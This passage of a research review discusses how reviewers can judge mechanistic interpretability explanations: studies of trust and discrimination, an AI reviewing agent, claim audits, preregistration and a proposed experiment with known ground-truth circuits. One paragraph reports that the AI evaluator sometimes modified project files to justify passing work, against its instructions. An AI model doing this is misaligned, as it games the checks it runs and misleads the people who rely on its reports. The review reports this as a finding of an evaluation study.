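### Trust, accuracy and discrimination

| Study | Who judged | What the researchers could check against | What they measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chromik and colleagues | 147 people, mostly new to AI | The model's actual predictions | Felt understanding, test scores and average confidence |
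| Eiband and colleagues | 30 people | Which explanations were placebos | Trust in the system |
| *Explaining the Unexplainable* | 162 people | Whether people saw potentially misleading explanations | Trust in the system |
| Spillner and colleagues | People judging songs | The contest results | Whether people followed the AI |
| Smyth | People reading a model's answers | The correct answers | Confidence and discrimination |
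| Kaur and colleagues | Data scientists and engineers | Problems in the data or model | How people used the tools |
| Haklay and colleagues | GPT-5 | Experts' published labels | Agreement with the experts |
| Kirgis and colleagues | Authors of the original papers | Their own research on the question | Verdicts and confidence |

Only the experiments that Smyth describes measured discrimination directly. Chromik and colleagues recorded people's confidence in each prediction and whether the prediction was right, so discrimination could be calculated from their data, but only for people's confidence in their own predictions, not in an explanation. Eiband and colleagues came close by comparing trust in real and empty explanations, but each person saw at most one kind and the groups were small. The other studies of lay users measured trust or behaviour, which can change without people getting better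 or worse at recognising a false explanation.

Even the direct measurement differs from reviewing a circuit, because its participants judged whether an answer was right, and a right answer can come with a wrong explanation. None of these studies gave specialists both correct and incorrect mechanistic explanations and recorded their confidence in each.

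## Review methods that tie confidence to correctness

Reviewers of machine-learning papers often lack the time or resources to run the code. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) say that most AI reviewing tools have the same limitation, and so judge how appealing a paper's story is instead of whether it is true. Their AI system, MechEvalAgent, reruns interpretability research and looks for faults.

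### Running the experiments again

MechEvalAgent is built on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It receives a project's plan, code, data and report, and works through a checklist of pass-or-fail questions about three properties:

- *Coherence:* do the conclusions in the report match the results?
- *Reproducibility:* does the code run, and does a fresh attempt by an agent that has not seen the report give the same results to within 5%?
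- *Generalizability:* do the findings hold for at least one new model and one new example?

The team tested MechEvalAgent on 30 research outputs. An AI agent produced 20, ten by replicating known results and ten by investigating open questions, such as how a model recognises sarcasm. The other ten were code repositories from published research by people. Human evaluators applied the same checklists and also reran the code. This took them an average of 2.2 hours per output, and 3.35 hours for the repositories written by people. They found 87 problems. MechEvalAgent found 67 of these, plus 51 that the humans had missed.

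One of the replications concerned the GPT-2 circuit for choosing "Mary" over "John". The agent concluded that its results "strongly" supported the hypothesis. But the circuit it tested kept −4.2% of the model's preference for the right name, which means it slightly preferred "John". Wang and colleagues had measured 87% for their circuit. Someone who read only the agent's conclusion might well have believed it, because it agreed with the published account.

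In a project on acronyms, the research agent had calculated its main score from only the first 20 examples without saying so. The score was 0.66, compared with 0.72 on the full set. In another project, disabling the proposed circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of disabling random parts of the model. The human evaluators had noted only that the justification was insufficient.

The humans also caught mistakes that MechEvalAgent missed. In a project on instructions in several languages, they noticed that a figure reported for a neuron came from one translation task, not from an average over all the tasks.

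These results come from a small evaluation. The three human evaluators all co-wrote the paper, and only one of them assessed each output, so there is no way to tell how often two people would have agreed. The same three people rated the quality of MechEvalAgent's judgements at over 4.7 out of 5 on average. MechEvalAgent also had an advantage in finding faults, because it ran three times and failed an item if any run failed it. Some of its disagreements with the humans were about whether repeated code was redundant, which has little to do with whether an account is true. The count of 51 is also uncertain, because the per-project averages that Bai and colleagues give would add up to about 137 extra problems.

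The team also tested a version of the evaluator that read only the final report. It failed too much work, and its agreement with the humans was far below the full system's figure of over 80%. This does not fit the idea that a good narrative is always enough to persuade, which would predict that the evaluator passed too much work. But the evaluator was an AI system answering questions such as whether someone could restore the project's software, and it may have answered "no" when the report didn't include the answer. We can therefore learn little from this result about how a person would respond to the same report.

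The full system sometimes had the opposite fault of avoiding negative feedback. In early runs, it occasionally changed the project's files to justify a pass, although its instructions forbade this. Stricter instructions nearly eliminated the problem, but a reviewer who relies on such a system still needs to check what it did.

Rerunning an experiment corrects false beliefs about what it found but does much less to correct wrong interpretations of real results. The probes that detected sentiment in randomised copies of BERT would give the same scores on a second run, as would the circuit tests in which Geng and colleagues found that the worse circuit scored higher. A failure in MechEvalAgent's checks is therefore more informative than a pass, and Bai and colleagues accept that passing does not guarantee quality.

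### Comparing the words with the evidence

A reviewer with less time can check whether an account's claims go beyond what its methods can establish. Joshi and colleagues based their audit of 186 claims from 50 papers on computer scientist Judea Pearl's three-rung "causal ladder." The questions below apply this ladder to the GPT-2 circuit.

| Rung | Question | Typical method | Wording that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
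| Association | Does this head's activity tell us which name occurred twice? | A probe | "predicts" |
| Intervention | Does changing the activity change the answer, on average? | Activation patching | "affects" |
| Counterfactual | For this sentence, would the model have said "John" if the head had behaved differently? | A test of whether the head is necessary | "computes", "the circuit" |

A claim has a gap if its wording belongs on a higher rung than its method. Of the 185 claims that could be scored, 99 (53.5%) had a gap, and 23 of those gaps were two rungs. In a typical two-rung gap, researchers train a probe and then write that the model "encodes" a concept. Gaps were about as common in the body of a paper as in its abstract, so the limited space in abstracts does not explain them.

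The main annotator was a language model, Claude Opus 4.5, under human oversight. The researchers had 43 of the claims checked against the original papers, and 16% needed corrections, mostly to the recorded location of the claim in the paper. Seven language models then classified every claim again from a fixed set of instructions. The share of claims with a gap ranged from 34% to 66% across the models. If phrases such as "the circuit" are only a naming convention, the main figure falls to 47%.

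Joshi and colleagues warn against citing the gap as evidence that interpretability findings are untrustworthy. They measured what a reader could take the words to mean, not what the authors meant or whether the results were right. They counted a hedged claim such as "may encode" the same as "encodes". One widely cited paper in their sample used strong wording to describe an algorithm found in a network, and several groups have since replicated its findings. A reviewer who finds a gap should therefore go back to the evidence before lowering their confidence.

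They also offer a seven-item checklist on which authors state what they measured, which rungs their method and claim are on, and which alternatives they have not ruled out. But the checklist and the audit do not agree on what "encodes" means. The checklist gives "X encodes Y" as an example of an association claim, whereas the audit placed "encodes" on the counterfactual rung. An author could follow the checklist, write "encodes" after training a probe, and still have a two-rung gap by the audit's rules.

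Better wording mainly helps with calibration, since a reader who knows that a result is only an association has less reason to be overconfident. It may do little for discrimination, because both true and false accounts can be modestly worded or overstated.

### Stating the assumptions

Lin and Liu searched ten papers, chosen to cover the main methods, for the assumptions that must hold before an experiment can support a causal claim. None of the papers had a section listing these assumptions. Five treated a good score as support for the causal claim without stating the assumptions separately, and three did so in part. The other two kept the score and the assumptions separate, but both were mainly critiques of the methods.

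An extension to 30 papers provides weaker evidence. Two people coded each paper from its abstract and basic details such as its title and venue. They agreed only 57% of the time on how fully a paper disclosed its assumptions, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.26 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Lin and Liu emphasise that none of the 30 papers had a section dedicated to assumptions, but an abstract would not normally show whether a paper had one.

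They want authors to say whether a claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, list its assumptions, test at least one, and explain what would change if an assumption were false. For the GPT-2 circuit, they list three assumptions:

1. The circuit contains every route by which the model identifies the right name.
2. Patching does not switch on a route that the model normally leaves unused.
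3. The gap between the scores for the two names captures the behaviour that matters.

Wang and colleagues tested whether their circuit was complete and reported that it failed the test in the worst cases. A numbered assumption beside that result would have shown readers at once which claim the failure weakened.

Nobody has tested whether reviewers judge accounts better when they see such a list of assumptions. Lin and Liu acknowledge that authors might paste in standard wording without thinking. A long list could even make a weak account look more rigorous, so a reviewer would need to ask what evidence supports each assumption.

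Assumptions can also turn out to be false after publication. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) describe two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory accounts of how a network does the same mathematical task. A third paper later found that each was partly right, but that their methods differed too much for a direct comparison. Someone who had read only one of the first two papers could have been confident in it and had no reason to look further.

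Lan and colleagues propose a public platform where researchers would post replications, failed attempts and criticisms at any time, and gradually turn the useful ones into guidelines. The platform would also record which experiments and assumptions each claim depends on. If one of these proved false, it would mark the claim as dubious and alert the people following it. Readers might have learned from such a record that head 24.5 of LLaMA-7B, which published research lists as a "value fetcher", usually promotes the wrong object.

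The platform is still a proposal, and it would need researchers to spend time on work that earns them little credit. Lan and colleagues suggest one incentive, public profiles that show a person's reviews and replications. They also want software to estimate how well supported each claim is, with people making the final judgement. These estimates could create a new illusion if readers trusted a precise-looking number more than the assumptions behind it justify.

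### What a reviewer could do differently

Other methods change how a reviewer reads an account. People have tested parts of some of them, but apparently never on specialists judging mechanistic accounts.

| Step | Error it addresses | Closest test so far |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the result of a new intervention | Believing a false account | A language model forecasting experiments |
| Explain the account back | Overestimating one's own understanding | Lay people and students explaining devices, a loan model and physics |
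| Name a rival account | Mistaking a possible mechanism for the only one | None with reviewers |
| Compare the results with predictions registered in advance | Mistaking an explanation fitted afterwards for a successful prediction | Researchers have used it in several studies, without measuring its effect on reviewers |

*Prediction* is the method most directly tied to correctness, because the reviewer says what should happen if the explanation is true and then finds out whether it does. *Predictive Credit* (2026) reports an experiment with 20 pairs of artificial learning tasks. In each pair, a linear rule generated the right answers for one task and a nonlinear rule generated them for the other. A language model forecast how much a learner's accuracy would change if the learner also received quadratic features, such as the squares of its inputs. Adding these features raised accuracy by an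 average of 11.4 percentage points in the nonlinear tasks and lowered it by 1.1 points in the linear ones.

| What the language model saw | Average error of its forecasts |
|---|---|
| A description of the task | 6.4 points |
| The description and a note on the true mechanism | 3.8 points |
| The description and the note from the other task in the pair | 8.2 points |

The true note improved the forecasts, and the false one made them worse than they were with no note. A reviewer who relied on a false account in the same way would tend to make wrong forecasts, which would give them a reason to doubt the account.

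This is a favourable case, however, because the notes strongly hinted at the result and the two mechanisms in each pair predicted very different outcomes. The notes also described the rule behind the data, not the inside of a network. The forecaster was a language model, so the experiment does not show that people would use the notes well or change their minds after a bad forecast.

A journal could try this by asking authors to withhold one intervention's result. Before seeing the result, the reviewer would write down a prediction, their confidence in it and how they derived it from the explanation. The choice of intervention would matter a lot. For the GPT-2 circuit, the reviewer would have to predict something inside the model, such as where the name mover heads attend, and not just the model's answers.

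A failed prediction could also mean that the reviewer misread the account, so reviewers need to record their reasoning. A reviewer who already knew the published circuit could predict correctly without using the account.

AI agents can follow a similar procedure. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that states the result it expects before each causal test of a component, and reports that the agent produces useful explanations. A human reviewer could read the agent's list of expected and actual results to see where the explanation was at risk of failing.

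*Explaining an account back* should show reviewers the gaps in their own understanding. For example, a reviewer of the GPT-2 circuit might have to explain how the S-inhibition heads change where the name movers attend. But explaining might lower confidence in true and false accounts alike, and it cannot show that an account is false if the reviewer has understood it perfectly.

*Naming a rival account* directs attention to what the experiments have not ruled out. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, argue that researchers should move from evidence to mechanism in steps, and return to earlier steps when new results call for it:

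1. Treat the choice of what to study, such as a neuron or a circuit, as a hypothesis.
2. Establish that the model uses the information found there.
3. Work out what role the part plays, beyond showing that it matters.
4. Find out how the parts depend on one another.
5. See which of these findings hold in other conditions or other versions of the network.

Researchers should ask at every step how far the result depends on their way of measuring it. To establish what role a part of a model plays, they should say what each rival explanation predicts, including which quantities should *not* change.

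An experiment on mice waiting to make a movement illustrates the fourth step. Activity in a region on each side of the brain predicted the coming movement. Each side might have maintained this activity independently, each might have served as a backup for the other, or the two might have depended on each other. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity pattern soon recovered, but when they silenced both, the pattern did not recover before the waiting period ended. This suggested that either side could maintain the activity and restore it in the other. Silencing only one side would have left more than one explanation open.

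Reviewers could apply the same reasoning to the backup heads in GPT-2 Small by asking what should happen when researchers disable the name movers alone, the backup heads alone, and both together. Hu and colleagues do not test whether their steps improve anyone's judgement. A reviewer might choose a weak rival explanation, reject it and become more confident for no good reason. Two rival explanations might also both be partly right, or predict the same results for everything researchers can measure. An independent reviewer who saw only the measurements and had to propose a mechanism might produce a stronger rival than one who had already read the paper's explanation.

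### Predictions made in advance

Preregistration means recording hypotheses and planned analyses before seeing the data. The author does this, but it helps reviewers with the problem of discarded drafts, because they can check whether the explanation came before the results or was adjusted to fit them.

Heck recommends preregistration to uncover illusions of understanding. He argues that a written hypothesis protects scientists against hindsight bias and makes it harder for them to ignore failures. Writing it also forces them to work out what their explanation implies, which may reveal missing steps. In a Registered Report, other researchers review whether the explanation and the plan are sound, and the limitations become part of the published record. Reviewers can judge the plan before any results exist, so an impressive result cannot influence their judgement.

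Heck also recommends formal models, which state an explanation as equations. These expose hidden assumptions and make predictions precise enough to be proven wrong. Researchers can test such a model by changing something that should affect only one of its quantities and checking that the others stay the same. Hu and colleagues ask for a similar test. Heck's article is an argument without new data, and he says that no single tool can guarantee a good explanation.

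Some AI researchers already work this way. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), a study of sign errors in language models' mathematics, made six predictions for each model and set a numerical threshold for passing each prediction. The researchers saved these in version control, which records every change to a file, before they calculated any result on the data they had set aside.

*Natural Ungrokking* (2026) goes further and lists every registered prediction as passed, failed or unscoreable. A prediction is unscoreable if the instrument or intervention did not work well enough to test it. The researchers also trained three extra networks and left them unexamined so that they could test registered predictions on them later.

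In *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026), a paper about merging models rather than explaining them, the researchers recorded how confident they were in each of 14 predictions. Seven held, four failed and three had mixed results. Fourteen predictions are too few to measure calibration well, but a research group that did this for every study would build a record reviewers could use.

Research plans often change, so a reviewer needs to know which analyses were added later. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) lists the analyses that its researchers had not registered. *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (2026) marks the controls added during revision as post hoc. It also reports that when the researchers repeated part of their work on a second collection of text, they found that one result was specific to the first. Readers can give these findings less weight than the planned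 ones.

These studies show that preregistration is practical in this field and that researchers will publish failed predictions. They do not show that seeing a registration helps reviewers judge accounts more accurately. A team could run an experiment privately and register its "prediction" afterwards, and a date in the team's own records is weaker evidence against this than a date in an independent registry. Authors could also choose predictions that are almost certain to succeed, for example that disabling a head will change the output.

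### An experiment with known answers

To test whether any of these steps helps, researchers need to know which of the mechanistic accounts they give specialists are correct. Ground-truth models make this possible because they are networks built or trained to have a known mechanism. *InterpBench* (2024) provides 86 small transformers with known circuits. Each is trained so that swapping the activity of a chosen part changes the output as the matching change in a known algorithm would, while the parts outside the circuit don't affect the output.

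Khan and colleagues provide a similar collection of 84 circuits, with descriptions of what 163 components do. A research team could use these descriptions to write the correct accounts.

For each network, the team would also write an incorrect account, for example by giving a component the wrong role or replacing a component with one that does nothing. The two versions should have the same length, structure, tone and number of technical terms. Before the main experiment, the team could show other researchers the texts without any results. If these readers could pick out the incorrect accounts from the writing alone, the team would have to rewrite them.

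Both versions would come with the same real measurements, at least one of which would have to fit the correct account better than the incorrect one. If nothing in the material distinguished the two versions, even a specialist could do no better than chance, and that result would reflect a flaw in the test rather than an illusion of understanding.

The team would then add an irrelevant sentence about the network's internals, like the one about the fruit feature, to half of the accounts. To control for length, the other half would get an equally long irrelevant sentence about something else, such as the number of training examples. No specialist would see the same network twice.

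Each specialist might read 12 accounts: three correct and three incorrect ones with the internal detail, and the same with the other sentence. They would state how likely each account is to be correct, from 0% to 100%, and separately rate how well they understand the mechanism. The team could reward honest confidence with the Brier score, a penalty equal to

(confidence − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 for a correct account and 0 for an incorrect one. Someone who gave 80% would lose 0.04 points if the account was correct and 0.64 if it was not. On average, people lose least by stating what they really believe.

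The main result would be discrimination, measured by the area under the curve. With 60 specialists and a typical area of about 0.7, sampling error alone would leave an uncertainty of roughly ±0.04. It would be harder to detect whether irrelevant detail reduces discrimination, because each specialist would read only six accounts of each kind. The area would have to fall by about 0.12 for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. Differences between networks would add to the uncertainty, so a real study might need more specialists.

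| Result | Hypothesis it would support |
|---|---|
| Confidence is high for correct and incorrect accounts alike, and the area is near 0.5 | Specialists believe coherent accounts whether or not they are correct |
| Confidence is higher for correct accounts, and the area is well above 0.5 | Specialists can tell the accounts apart, even if they are overconfident |
| Internal detail raises confidence equally in correct and incorrect accounts | Irrelevant detail causes overconfidence but does not harm discrimination |
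| Internal detail raises confidence mainly in incorrect accounts, and the area falls | Irrelevant detail makes false accounts harder to recognise |
| Internal detail raises ratings of understanding but not confidence | The seductive allure effect changes how well specialists feel they understand, but not what they believe |
| Internal detail lowers confidence in correct accounts | Specialists penalise padding, as the students in Göttingen seemed to |
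| Internal detail changes nothing | Any seductive allure effect among specialists is too small for the experiment to detect |

The specialists should know that half of the accounts are incorrect. Otherwise, someone who reasonably assumed that most were correct, as they might for published papers, would look overconfident. This would distort the measure of calibration much more than the measure of discrimination.

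Every account in this design is coherent, so the experiment would not measure how much coherence adds to specialists' confidence. To measure that, the team would also need versions that present the same claims and evidence in a disjointed order. Comparing the two versions would also show whether coherence raises confidence as much for incorrect accounts as for correct ones.

The same material could test the review steps. The team would randomly assign specialists to only read the account, explain it back, name a rival account, or predict a new result and then see it. Every group would get the same amount of time, since any improvement might otherwise come from longer thought. If explaining the account back lowered confidence but left the area unchanged, it would reduce overconfidence without helping anyone choose between accounts. A larger area among those who made predictions would be the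 first direct evidence that a review step makes specialists' confidence depend more on whether an account is correct.

Using these networks would limit how far the results apply. An account of a small transformer with a single known circuit can be plainly right or wrong, but an account of a large language model may be partly right, or one of several that fit the same measurements. *InterpBench* presents its networks as a minimum standard and argues that a method that fails on them will not give faithful results on the most advanced models. The same reasoning could apply to reviewers. It would be worrying if specialists were poor at telling right accounts of these networks from wrong ones, but doing well would not guarantee that they could judge an account of a much larger model.
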